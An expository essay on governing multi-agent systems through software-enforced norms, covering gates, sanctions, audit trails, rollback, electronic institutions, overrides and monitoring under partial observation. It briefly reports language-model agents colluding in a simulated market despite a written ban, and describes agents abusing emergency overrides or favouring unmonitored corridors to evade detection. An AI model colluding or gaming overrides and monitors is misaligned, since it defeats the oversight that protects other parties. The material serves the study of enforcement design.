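# Governing autonomous multi-agent systems with implemented norms, audit trails and rollback

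## What it means to govern machines by implemented norms

An autonomous multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that each choose their own actions while sharing a space, data or a market. Examples include the trading programs on an exchange and the robots in a large warehouse. These machines often have different owners, so nobody can keep order just by programming all of them well. The owners need common rules and a way to enforce them. They can write the rules in ordinary language and leave the hard cases to judgement, or they can build the rules into the machinery through which the agents act, such as a gate, a database or the system that accepts orders on an exchange. Rules built in this way are called implemented norms.

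### Two fleets and one aisle

Suppose two firms, A and B, each run a fleet of robots in the same warehouse. The fleets share an aisle wide enough for one robot. If one of A's robots enters from the north while one of B's is coming up from the south, they meet and neither can pass.

Each robot is an agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own actions towards a goal. A and B are controlling parties, which are people, firms or programs that can decide what an agent must do. The warehouse owner is also a controlling party if it can order every robot to stop during a fire alarm. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do.

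Suppose the firms agree that robots shall "give way when reasonable". People use rules like this all the time, but somebody has to judge who should have yielded when A's robot is carrying ice cream, B's is empty and already two metres in, and each firm's programmers have their own idea of what is reasonable. The rule is a socially interpreted norm, because people or agents must judge what it means in each case.

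Now suppose the warehouse puts a gate at each end of the aisle, and a small program, called the lock, controls both gates. When a robot requests entry, the lock opens the gate only if its count of robots in the aisle is zero, then sets the count to one. When a sensor detects the robot leaving, the lock resets the count to zero. "One robot at a time" is now an implemented norm because software and hardware check its conditions and carry out its consequences. The lock is the enforcer, the component that applies implemented norms.

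A rule about robots in an aisle still depends on human judgement, but an engineer exercises it in advance by deciding that a robot counts as "in the aisle" once its front wheels cross the sensor. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) separates this kind of decision from enforcement. Designers must settle what the norm's terms, such as "personal data", refer to in the system at hand, and they must also get the agents to comply.

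The gates achieve compliance by regimentation, which makes a violation impossible by blocking the action. The warehouse could instead use sanctioning, which detects violations and penalises them. It would leave the aisle open, have a camera read the number on each robot, and charge a firm £50 whenever its robot enters while another is inside. Both designs are implemented norms, but only sanctioning lets a firm choose to break the rule. A can send its robot in whenever a late delivery would cost more than £50, even if detection never fails. Grossi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two chess games played under the same rules. On a computer board, nobody can move a rook like a bishop. On an open board with a flawless automatic referee, a player can make the illegal move to distract the opponent and take the penalty.

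Gates are probably the safer choice for a narrow aisle, but in other places they are slow or unavailable. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making the carrier wait while each addressee opens the parcel, but the service would be much worse. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, notes that no library can make it impossible to keep a book past two weeks. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, offers a useful test: designers can regiment what exists inside the software, but can only regulate what lies outside it. A bank can make sure that an account never goes below zero, but it cannot stop the customer writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Likewise, the lock can guarantee that it never opens a gate while its count is one, but not that no crate falls off a robot and blocks the way.

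Sanctioning has a complication of its own, which is that it creates more norms. Someone must check for violations and someone must react to them, and these duties can go undone as well. Grossi and colleagues write this as a formula:

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

S is a set of norms, and Regiment(S) is the part that designers make impossible to violate. Enforce(X) is the set X plus norms that specify how to check for violations of X and react to them. The result is also a set of norms that needs implementing, so the process repeats until the designers regiment everything that is left or decide to tolerate violations at the last level. In the aisle example, the process ends at once if camera software bills A automatically. If a night manager decides whether to send the bill, someone has to check the manager's decisions too.

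### The enforcer's cycle

A fully equipped enforcer repeats six steps: observe, predict, permit or block, penalise, record, and undo. The simple lock covers only some of these, and a single morning of problems in the aisle is enough to show why a warehouse would want the others.

When A's robot requests entry, the lock can detect only the request and the state of its sensors, not A's reasons for sending the robot. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum build this limit into their guidelines in *Norms in Multiagent Systems* by treating every outside agent as a black box whose internal state the system can neither observe nor control.

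A lock that counts robots does not need to predict anything. A better lock would have an internal model, a representation of the world that it uses to predict the effects of actions. From the length of the aisle and the robot's speed and battery level, it could predict that the robot will stop halfway, and keep the gate shut. The guarantee is then only as good as the model. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, notes that a heating system's verifier can guarantee that a forbidden command does not execute, but the room may still drift past its temperature limit because of a disturbance that the model left out. In addition to blocking, Ghoroghi therefore calls for a certified fallback for the equipment when a command is refused and monitoring when one is permitted.

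Suppose the battery is fine and the gate opens. A's robot drives in and stays for ten minutes, which keeps B out but breaks no rule about entry. If the warehouse has a norm against dawdling, this calls for a penalty, which requires a record of what happened. An audit trail is a lasting record of actions and decisions from which others can reconstruct and check events. It has to support attribution, which means linking an action to the agent that took it and to the party answerable for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this to licence plates, which connect a car to a person through a registry. Similarly, B can use a number painted on the robot to identify A only if someone keeps a list that connects the number to A.

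The last step is undoing an action. If the lock has reserved the aisle for a robot that never shows up, the lock can cancel the reservation. This is rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. If A's robot has crushed one of B's crates, rollback is impossible, and the only remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a payment. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between a blocked message in a software system, which leaves nothing physical behind, and a collision or a dropped object, which may be irreversible.

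Rollback can also implement a norm. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre imagine a rule against throwing a six with a die. The only way to prevent a six is to forbid the throw, but a system can allow the throw and undo it if a six comes up. Databases do something similar when they accept an update provisionally and reverse it if it conflicts with another.

### Where the idea came from

The study of norms for machines began partly in legal theory. In 1993 the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot proposed that law and computer systems are both instances of normative systems, a term that covers "interacting agents whose behaviour can usefully be regarded as governed by norms" (quoted in Logrippo, *Normative Systems*, 2007). In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), they worked with the library regulations of Imperial College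 and argued that designers need deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, as soon as they must separate what ought to be the case from what is. A library has to represent both that a book was due on Friday and that it is still out. The camera with its £50 charge also needs this separation, whereas the lock on the aisle does not as long as its gates work.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered how to govern robots in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Having one person program them all was unrealistic, and letting the robots negotiate every encounter, or appeal each time to a central arbiter, risked overloading the system. They instead proposed social laws, which are restrictions that all programmers accept in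 advance, such as keeping to the right.

They proved what such laws can achieve for robots on a grid of n by n cells, like the paths in a warehouse. Under their first traffic law, every robot moves constantly along one fixed, snaking loop through all the cells. No two robots collide and each can reach any goal, but the trip can take a number of steps proportional to n². On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot may need 9,999 moves to reach the cell just behind it. Their other law assumes that robots can sense neighbours one cell away. It lays one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at a junction to whichever robot arrives first, with ties going to robots travelling along columns. Robots can then plan nearly optimal routes and still never collide.

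The junction rule is as precise as the lock, but nothing enforces it. Shoham and Tennenholtz's guarantee depends on all programmers following the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later conceded that this was a gap, because some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. For example, a firm that gains when its robots jump the queue at a junction has a reason to program them to do so.

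From about 2001, researchers developed electronic institutions to enforce norms. An electronic institution is a software environment with defined roles, conversations and norms, where outside agents can act only through the institution's own components. On the AMELI platform, as Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe it, each agent communicates with the others through a "governor". The governor enforces the protocol by regimenting agents' messages, filtering out any that the protocol does not list. It also keeps track of obligations, such as the duty to pay after winning an auction. However, the platform's rule language could not express prohibitions, permissions or sanctions, and the only actions it covered were messages.

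That last restriction matters a great deal for robots and buildings. Ghoroghi observes that an electronic institution's sanctions work only if agents value something the institution controls, whereas a check placed between a decision and a motor works "by causation rather than by convention". Engineers have long used such interlocks, but Ghoroghi considers it new for one to serve several parties with conflicting interests, who are owed reasons and a means of appeal.

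Over the same years, the field's definition of a normative multi-agent system changed. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre report two versions from its workshops. In the 2005 version, agents can decide whether to follow the norms. The 2007 version is about mechanisms that represent, communicate, detect, modify and enforce norms. Under the 2005 definition the gated aisle hardly qualifies, because the robots have nothing to decide, and Noriega and colleagues agree that a constraint nobody can violate looks more like a law of physics than a norm. The gate is that kind of constraint for the robots, but it is still a rule for A and B, because the warehouse owner chose it, either firm can object to it, and a technician can reprogram it.

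### The same contrast under other names

The literature usually uses other terms for the distinction between "implemented" and "socially interpreted" norms. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues contrast declarative norms, which state what should be so, with operational norms, which a system can execute. Logrippo separates a requirements style from a rule style. "Thou shalt not steal" is a requirement with no consequence attached. Examples of the rule style are Hammurabi's code, which sets repayment at thirty times the value for cattle stolen from a god or the court, and a firewall instruction to drop every packet from a given address.

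Another common distinction, between regimentation and regulation, divides cases differently. Noriega and colleagues, who credit it to Jones and Sergot, use "regulation" for any arrangement in which agents could disobey but choose not to. The automatic £50 charge is regulation in their sense, and it is also an implemented norm.

There is a good case for leaving norms open to interpretation, but an agent that can interpret a norm may still not obey it. Legislators write abstractly on purpose, so that a rule lasts and fits circumstances they did not foresee, as Vazquez-Salceda et al. (2008) point out in *From human regulations to regulated software agents' behavior*. Language models have made the case stronger, since a robot or program can now read "give way when reasonable" and produce a sensible answer. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents the models as an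 alternative to translating every norm into logic by hand. However, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Institutional AI* that a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement among simulated firms.

Some designs combine the agents' own judgment with automatic enforcement. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents receive their norms in plain language and can report one another. In the simplest version, each agent decides whether to report based on its own reading of the situation, and the system automatically removes any agent that is reported. The removed agent earns nothing from then on.

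Language models also challenge some of the older theory. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that definitions from normative multi-agent systems assume a cognitive mechanism designed by the experimenter, whereas researchers may not know what mechanism is at work in a language model. This is a serious problem for placing norms inside the agent, but much less of one for enforcing them from outside. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) lists "norm-unaware" agents as a separate category that external mechanisms can regiment. A gate, for example, can stop a robot whose program doesn't contain the rule. Chan and colleagues draw a comparison with road safety, where it makes sense to fund both driver training and external controls such as traffic lights.

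### Agents from different owners in 2026

The shared aisle is now an ordinary industrial problem. A new international standard, ISO 21423:2026, gives mobile robots from different manufacturers a common format for announcing their position, speed and condition. O'Shei (2026) reports in *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets* that, until now, warehouse operators mostly had to divide the floor into rigid zones or pay an integrator to connect the fleets' software. O'Shei adds that a shared message format does not settle who yields. A's robot and B's robot can exchange their exact positions and still block each other in the aisle.

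Software agents are spreading faster than robots. By 20 November 2026, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) described agents as a mass-market consumer product, after a period in which expert users had them book restaurants and tennis courts and register with doctors. A tennis court at six o'clock is like a single-lane warehouse aisle in that only one party can use it at a time, and the agents that want it belong to strangers. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

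## Turning a written rule into one that software enforces

The lock on the warehouse aisle enforces a rule that an engineer wrote for a gate. Most rules are first written for people, in statutes, contracts and house regulations, and their authors expect readers to fill the gaps. The rule "Do not assign an organ to a patient before checking that the two are compatible" is clear, but software cannot enforce it until someone decides which event counts as an assignment, how the system will detect one, and what should happen when nobody has done the check.

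### The five parts of an enforceable norm

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues proposed that designers write down at least five things for every norm. The norm condition is the rule itself, including when it applies. The violation condition is a formula that is true when someone has broken the rule. The detection mechanism is a list of actions the system uses to detect violations. The sanction is a plan for dealing with the violator, and the repairs are a plan for returning the system to an acceptable state.

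The norm condition follows a small grammar. It starts with OBLIGED, PERMITTED or FORBIDDEN, then names an agent and a state or action, with an optional condition (IF) and deadline (BEFORE or AFTER). One example obliges an allocator to assign a heart to a recipient within six hours of its extraction. The violation condition for a conditional obligation can be derived directly from the norm. If an agent must bring about P whenever C holds, a violation is a situation in which C holds and P does not. Designers also set a reaction time, and the violation starts only when that time runs out, because otherwise every agent would be in breach the moment a duty arose.

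Their fullest example comes from the regulations on organ and tissue allocation. In plain words, it runs as follows.

| Part | Organ-allocation example |
|---|---|
| Norm condition | The allocator must not assign an organ to a recipient if it has not ensured that they are compatible |
| Violation condition | Compatibility not ensured AND organ assigned |
| Detection mechanism | Raise an alarm when an assignment starts; check whether the compatibility test is done |
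| Sanction | Inform the board of the violation |
| Repairs | Stop the assignment; record the violation in the incident log; set an alarm for the end of the compatibility test; check that the test is done; resume the assignment |

For example, an allocation program might start to assign a kidney without a test. The enforcer has put "assign" on the platform's list of actions to watch, so the platform signals the enforcer as soon as the assignment begins. The signal doesn't indicate whether the assignment is legal, so the enforcer looks for a completed test. It finds none, informs the board, halts the assignment and writes an entry in the incident log. When the test is finished, it lets the assignment continue.

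The sanction here is only a report, so people on the board still have to decide what the allocator deserves. The last row contains a log entry and a recovery plan, which are the beginnings of an audit trail and a way to undo mistakes. But the plan has no step for a test that never finishes or an organ that does not match, and if the organ is a heart, time spent waiting counts against the six hours that the other norm allows.

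The example also shows how easily a formal rule can differ from what its author meant. The alarm goes off when an assignment starts, but the violation condition requires a finished one. Strictly speaking, the enforcer stops the violation before it happens and then logs it as though it had happened. The printed formula also lacks a closing bracket. If a programmer put it at the end, the condition would become "not (tested and assigned)", which is true whenever no organ has been assigned.

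### Electronic institutions

The five-part description needs a platform that can raise the alarm. Work on electronic institutions in the early 2000s supplied one, made up of two programs, ISLANDER and AMELI. Designers use the ISLANDER editor to draw an institution's roles, norms and conversations (called "scenes"), and AMELI runs the result. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) demonstrate AMELI on a market where both buyers and sellers submit prices.

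Governors and scene managers together enforce the rules in this market. Traders reach one another only through their governors. When a buyer bids, its governor forwards the bid to the scene manager running that conversation. The scene manager checks whether the protocol allows a bid at this point and whether the values satisfy the designer's constraints. If so, it updates the shared record of the conversation and sends the bid to the traders concerned through their governors. Otherwise, the buyer's governor reports the failure and no other trader receives the bid. In the demonstration, the buyer BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected it.

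No filter can force an agent to send a message, so AMELI handles obligations differently, splitting each one into two rules. When a trader accepts an offer, the first rule adds a duty to pay to the list that the governor keeps for that trader. It also creates the second rule, with the names and amounts filled in, which deletes the duty once the payment message arrives. If the message never arrives, the duty stays on the list, and AMELI's rule language has no sanctions for this.

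Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, tried to fill this gap with the five-part description. Their objection to the existing platforms was that filtering every message severely limits the agents' autonomy. They wanted agents to be able to break a rule and face the consequences, so they translated each norm into a test that the platform runs on the messages it has seen. With ⊥ as the mark for a violation, the two basic translations are:

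Obliged to send message m if C: (C ∧ ¬sent(m)) → ⊥

Forbidden to send message m if C: (C ∧ sent(m)) → ⊥

A permission has no translation, since nobody can violate one. The sanction and the repairs become duties for the institution's enforcing agents. In one example, if an agent smokes during a scene, an enforcing agent must take 50 from the smoker's credit.

### Making abstract terms concrete

These translations assume that every word in the norm matches a message or action on the platform, but often there is no match. *The role of Norms and Electronic Institutions*, a set of slides, gives the example of a rule that forbids discrimination between potential organ recipients on grounds such as age. A logician can write this as F(discriminate(x, y, age)), where F means "forbidden", but no step in the allocation procedure is an action called "discriminate". If an allocator ranks patients by how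 many years they might live with the organ, someone must decide whether that ranking breaks the rule.

The usual tool for this is a "counts-as" rule, which connects an abstract term to concrete events. Aldewereld and colleagues' auction house, for instance, obliges participants to identify themselves on entry, and its designers stipulate that giving the manager a certificate, which the manager then checks, counts as doing so. Another auction house could define identification differently. A counts-as rule can also leave the judgement with people and make only its result available to software. Singh and Chopra (2018), in *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications*, mention a norm that depends on whether a patient's tumour is benign. In a hospital, a tumour board decides this, so its statement that the tumour is benign counts as the tumour being benign.

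Designers sometimes replace a norm with a different one that is easier to enforce. In an auction, for example, the winning bidder has a duty to pay, but a bidder whose program disconnects afterward is hard to punish. Aldewereld and colleagues suggest that everyone pay a deposit on entry, which the auction house returns when they leave or uses to cover an unpaid purchase. The deposit rule is much easier to enforce, but it excludes honest buyers who can't spare the cash, and a winner can still default on any part of the price above the deposit.

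Even a numerical rule leaves choices to the programmer. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) identifies the researchers as Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson. All the programs used the same sensor record of an hour-long commute. Some issued no tickets, while at least one issued a ticket for every reading above the limit. The law did not specify whether ten consecutive readings above the limit were ten offences or one, or how to treat hills, which pushed the car over the limit even with cruise control set correctly.

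The programmers had no legal training and did not consult each other, so a government department with lawyers would probably produce less variation. But it would still have to make these choices, and a driver who knows only the number on the sign could not guess what it chose.

Software can check part of this work. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, built a system for rules at several levels, such as a human rights charter, a directive below it and national regulations below that. The system checks whether the concrete rules at the bottom can apply in a way that violates the abstract ones above. If they can, it proposes the smallest additions, deletions or changes that would restore compliance. King's main case study covers the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its rules on data retention. The system can catch contradictions that a drafter might miss, but it only compares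 one formal text with another, so it cannot detect a mistake in how someone formalised "privacy" in the charter.

### Exceptions between rules

Legal texts tend to state a default and put its exceptions elsewhere. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues take an example from the Dutch rules on police registers of serious crime. Article 13.1 requires the system to record every automated retrieval of data unless a decree of the Minister of Justice exempts it. Article 13.5 lifts this duty if the retrieval results from a linkage and a report of the linkage exists. If an officer retrieves data through a reported linkage and no decree applies, the two articles conflict over whether the system must record the retrieval.

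A lawyer would see at once that the second article is an exception to the first. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (Sileno, 2024) lists the formal criteria that legal systems use to resolve such conflicts, which favour the more specific rule, the higher-ranking one or the later one. A program that cannot apply these criteria cannot avoid the conflict by doing nothing because, as Sileno points out, a system that is both required to do something and prohibited from doing it obeys the prohibition whenever it stalls.

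Logics exist in which one rule can defeat another while the program runs, but Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues knew of no efficient implementation. They recommend that designers resolve every conflict beforehand and give the enforcer a single rule:

Record IF NOT exempt by decree AND NOT (from a linkage AND linkage reported)

The enforcer now has one condition to test and no conflict to resolve, but the software is harder to update when the law changes. For example, parliament might add an exception to the exception, so that the system must always record retrievals about children. A programmer must then work out where the new clause belongs in the combined condition, because the software no longer stores the two articles separately. This takes a minute with two articles, but when there are two hundred and many modify one another, a small amendment can mean reworking the whole translation.

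For laws that change often, they suggest keeping the articles separate in a master version. Article 13.1 carries the extra condition "and no exception to 13.1 applies", while Article 13.5 states when such an exception does apply. A program merges the two, so an amendment changes one entry in the master version and the program produces a new combined rule. They described this as work in progress. Installing the result is easy, at least on AMELI, where Esteva and colleagues only had to load a new specification file. A person still has to recognise that a new article is an exception and identify which rule it applies to.

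### The case for implemented norms

One attraction of enforcing rules in software is predictability. A smart contract, which is a program on a shared ledger that carries out an agreement automatically, is open for anyone to read. Singh and Chopra criticize smart contracts but accept that parties who understand one can know in advance how it will behave. King claims more broadly that designers and judges who apply the same formal reasoning to the same rules will reach the same judgements. But although each of the 52 speeding programs was perfectly consistent, a driver had to know which one was running to predict its results.

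The argument from speed is harder to dispute. *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* draws on Singh's work on the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year project through which research institutions share buoys, underwater vehicles and data. The project expected thousands of participants, tens of thousands of physical resources such as gliders, and perhaps millions of datasets. Singh writes that institutions at the time arranged this sharing "by phone call". Phone calls can work for two laboratories sharing one glider, but they are too slow when an oil spill brings in hundreds of requests at once.

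Finally, an implemented norm does not rely on an agent's goodwill. Esteva and colleagues built AMELI for outside agents that might be selfish or fraudulent, and its filter treats them all alike. In the simulated market of the previous section, language models kept colluding despite a written ban, which suggests that even a clear instruction is a poor substitute for enforcement.

### Does the meaning survive?

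Sileno sets out to answer the best-known legal objection, which comes from the scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. A legislature enacts a written law, an official applies it, and a court can later decide that the official misread it. Code combines these steps, "collapsing the distance between legislator, executive and court". A driver with a paper ticket can argue that the law was never about hills, but when the fine is automatic, a programmer answered that question months earlier. On this view, vague words such as "reasonable" are useful because they keep the argument open.

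Sileno concedes that "we cannot be sure of any formalization, ever", but regards the collapse as a gap in current technology that designers could close. Sileno proposes that they assume the code will sometimes be wrong and build in points where people or other programs with the right authority can appeal or overrule a decision. In the speeding case, a court could cancel a ticket and send back a ruling on hills, which would then change the program. The proposal is conceptual and untested, but all of it looks technically feasible.

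The objection still applies to some terms more than others. The two firms in the warehouse lose almost nothing by agreeing that a robot is "in the aisle" once its front wheels cross a sensor, because neither meant anything deeper by the phrase. Defining "discriminate" this way loses more, because people care about a wrong that no list of forbidden steps fully captures.

*Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) describes a hypothetical lender whose algorithm uses no racial criterion and breaks no lending norm, yet turns down worthy black applicants. A regulator calls the lender to account, finds it blameless, and then tightens the norms and requires lenders to report their outcomes every quarter. The fault comes to light because someone looks at the results. An appeal procedure would help only if a rejected applicant suspected a problem, and in organ allocation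 even a successful appeal might come too late.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

The conflicting Dutch articles are at least both written down. A good reason for breaking a rule is harder to handle when the rule's drafters didn't foresee it. In Singh and Chopra's example, a hospital forbids nurses to share a patient's data without consent. A patient, Charlie, has an emergency and is in no condition to consent, and a nurse, Bob, sends the data to a cardiologist anyway. Software that enforced the rule by blocking access to the records would have stopped him.

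Singh and Chopra would replace smart contracts with what they call compacts. A compact is also a formal agreement on a shared ledger, but the software only checks the recorded events and reports whether each party has satisfied or violated the terms. Bob's act therefore goes through, and the software marks a violation. This activates a second norm, the hospital's promise to its patients to investigate any sharing without consent. The investigators may penalise Bob or reward him. Nearly everything here is an implemented norm, including the trigger for the inquiry, and only the verdict is left to people. Singh and Chopra also keep some blocking, since a program still validates events before they enter the ledger so that the parties do not argue about the facts.

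An override is a simpler remedy, and it can make a system that does block actions workable. Chopra and Singh describe a driverless car with a device that disables it after more than an hour of driving without a roadworthiness certificate, unless the owner declares an emergency. This spares the designer from listing every possible emergency, but "emergency" is now the abstract term. A device that required proof would strand an owner whose proof was in the wrong form, while one that accepts any declaration restrains only owners who expect to be questioned later. Overrides therefore need to be recorded and reviewed. Whoever abuses one must also stand to lose by it, because a software agent that can declare emergencies without consequences for its controlling party has a strong incentive to declare them often. Where the harm is permanent, as with an incompatible organ, a later review comes too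 late to prevent it.

The other familiar reply is to let agents violate the norm at a price, like the £50 charge for entering an occupied aisle. Chopra and Singh think this changes the norm. A nurse who risks a bonus by giving a controlled drug without a prescription is now accountable only for either obeying the rule or paying, and after paying owes nobody an explanation. The price is also the same whether the nurse was saving a dying patient or was just careless.

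That is a serious flaw in a hospital, but it hardly matters in the warehouse. If £50 covers B's delay, B has little reason to care why A's robot went in. A price works well when money makes up for the loss, unless people want to judge the motive.

All of these cases are invented. In one from Singh, a researcher breaks an agreement by telling the press about a hidden algae bloom, and an inquiry excuses the violation on public health grounds. The cases show that justified violations can happen, but not how often. If one robot in a million has a good reason to enter an occupied aisle, the owner should keep the gate. A hospital probably sees justified violations every week, so it should be much slower to install a gate.

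### Who answers to whom

The last objection concerns accountability, which Chopra and Singh define as a relation in which one party may call on another to explain its conduct. They hold that this relation exists even when nobody can trace what happened. For example, a patient can hold a hospital accountable for leaked records even if the attacker left no trail. If they are right, enforcement software cannot create accountability, because one party's standing to demand an explanation comes from its dealings with the other.

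Software can at least represent the relation, though early platforms hardly did. AMELI stores an obligation as an agent, a message and a scene, with no entry for a party who may complain if the message never comes. Singh's format has five entries: the subject who bears the norm, the object to whom it is owed, the organisation in which it arises, the condition that brings it into force and the condition that completes it. In the warehouse, A would be the subject of the ban on entering an occupied aisle, B the object and the warehouse the organisation. The software could then notify B of a breach and pass B's complaint to the warehouse. B could also release A from the ban for an afternoon when B's robots are all charging, which a plain lock would not let B do.

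Even with all five entries filled in, somebody at the warehouse has to listen to A's explanation and decide whether it is good enough. None of the replies answers this part of the objection, but it is a reason to back up the enforcer with people rather than remove it. The participants in Ethereum, a shared ledger, had to make a similar judgment after a thief exploited the code of the DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum as a smart contract. They could reverse the theft only because a large fraction of them agreed to do so.

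Singh's design uses both kinds of norm. The platform blocks any action a participant isn't authorised to take inside the shared system, where software carries out every action. Outside it, where a borrower physically holds an instrument or can publish data on another website, the organisation relies on prohibitions, each with a sanction. Singh also distinguishes the power to do something from permission to do it. A system administrator can create an account for a new member, and the account works immediately, but the rules forbid creating it without the membership department's approval. If that approval was never given, the organisation can revoke the account and sanction the administrator.

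## What an enforcer can observe and predict

Sanctions work only on violations the enforcer can detect. A ban on publishing borrowed data, for example, deters nobody if the lender never learns of the publication. Some violations can be detected with a quick lookup, while others can only be guessed at from indirect signs. Sometimes an enforcer must also predict what an agent will be able to do, because an agent can obey every rule now and still end up with no lawful move later.

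### Levels of verifiability

In 2004, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues sorted norms into five levels by how hard they are for a system to check. The levels depend on whether a machine could verify the norm at all, given enough time and resources, and whether it could do so quickly and with few resources at any moment.

| Level | Example | Advice to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check at any time | Only someone with full control of a register may appoint regular users | Check whenever necessary |
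| Cheap after adding a tool | A buyer must bid at least once before leaving an auction house | Add the tool and check through it |
| Too costly to check all the time | Security searches of airline passengers | Check at quiet times, on a schedule or at random |
| Visible, but the system cannot judge it | An administrator must correct wrong data in a police register | Pass the question to people or agents with other information |
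| Visible only indirectly | One auctioneer sends another a message that the system cannot detect | Find something observable that gives it away |

A norm's level depends partly on the system around it. In the auction house, searching the logs of every round each time a buyer leaves would be slow, but the check is instant if the platform sets a flag when a buyer first bids. Similarly, checking thousands of deadlines every second would waste a lot of effort, so the platform should have a clock that signals the enforcer when a deadline passes.

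A flag cannot show that a suspect's address in the police register is wrong, or that an officer has broken a rule against holding more personal information than an investigation needs. The system can list everything the officer has looked up, but someone who knows the case must decide whether it was too much.

Delayed checks use few resources, but they limit what the enforcer can do about a violation. A nightly check of the register finds an unauthorised appointment within a day, soon enough to cancel it, but checking the warehouse aisle nightly would detect a collision too late to prevent the damage.

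### Histories that look the same

Sensors often cover only part of what a norm is about. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) analyses how this affects enforcement. It describes a monitor as a function m. If r is the true history of the system, m(r) is the set of histories that the monitor considers possible. The monitor reports a violation if every history in m(r) breaks the norm, and compliance if every one obeys it. Otherwise it cannot decide.

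Their example is similar to the shared aisle. Two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. If both are waiting, the car from the right must go first, and the two must never be on the stretch together. Suppose a monitor checks only whether the left car gets through before the right one. It correctly reports a violation if the left car does. But if both cars enter together and leave together, the monitor misses the violation because it cannot distinguish this from a lawful crossing.

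This monitor can miss violations, but it never raises a false alarm. The true history is always in m(r), so if every history in m(r) is a violation, the true one is too. A false alarm can occur only if a monitor wrongly excludes the true history, as when a noisy camera registers a car on an empty road. The same error can also lead a monitor to clear a driver who broke the rules.

Monitors miss less when combined, because a history remains possible only if it fits what all of them observe. In the road example, the left car can break the norm by entering while the right car waits, while the right car is already on the stretch, or at the same moment as the right car. Bulling and colleagues assign one monitor to each case. Together the three monitors catch every violation, which none of them can do alone. If the monitors belong to different owners, the owners must also agree to share their data.

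If better sensors are too expensive, the designer can change the norm instead. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) showed how to compute a substitute norm that the existing monitor can check perfectly. No other such substitute catches more violations of the original norm. This is reasonable for a warehouse that writes its own rules, but Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, point out that an online marketplace cannot change trading law to suit its sensors.

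### Inferring moves that no camera recorded

Criado and Such have the monitor infer the actions it doesn't observe, without changing the norm or the cameras. In their example, three robots move between six offices, labelled a to f, and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. The monitor has a record that robot 1 starts in a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e.

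In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from a to b. Robots 2 and 3 both move into a through corridors without cameras. Both moves break the rule, since robot 1 was in a when they set off.

In the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving a. Robot 3 was in e one step earlier, so it must have moved from e to a, and the monitor can now identify that move as a violation. Robot 2 never appears on camera, but the only corridors from d lead to a and e, and both offices were occupied, so robot 2 broke the norm whichever way it went. Criado and Such call this a "discovered" violation, because the monitor can identify who broke the norm but not which move broke it. They suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should treat the violation as the least serious of the possible ones.

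Even when some of a robot's actions are unknown, the monitor can prove that the robot did something forbidden or fulfilled a duty. It cannot prove that the robot did nothing forbidden, because that would require knowing everything the robot did.

Criado and Such simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. With cameras in 40% of the corridors, a monitor using only the cameras detected 31% of violations. Inference raised this to 52%, including 12 percentage points of discovered violations. With cameras in 80% of the corridors, inference raised detection from 78% to 95%. These results come from a fast method that considers each robot's possible moves separately. Searching through every combination of moves takes exponentially longer. It did no better than the fast method in small buildings, but about 18% better in more complicated scenarios, where actions depended on each other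 and some norms were obligations.

The simulated robots chose their moves at random. Real robots whose owners wanted to break the rule would favour corridors without cameras, so the detection rates would probably be lower. One response is to move the sensors around. *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* describes a monitor that considers the resources needed for observation and chooses which sensors to deploy.

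### Paying agents to monitor each other

The agents in a multi-agent system can act as monitors if they have an incentive to do so. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a payment scheme that provides one. In its example, agents publish posts on a website, and some posts break a norm, for instance by including copyrighted images. The scheme doesn't rely on fines, because an agent that owes a fine could leave and return under another name.

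Agents pay one token to publish a post. Tokens have no value outside the system. Before the post appears, the system asks for volunteers to check it and picks one at random. If the volunteer finds a violation, the system discards the post and gives the volunteer a reward. Otherwise the volunteer gets nothing. If a fraction b of posts contain violations, the reward is 1/b tokens, so that a check earns one token on average. For example, if one post in five contains a violation, the reward is five tokens.

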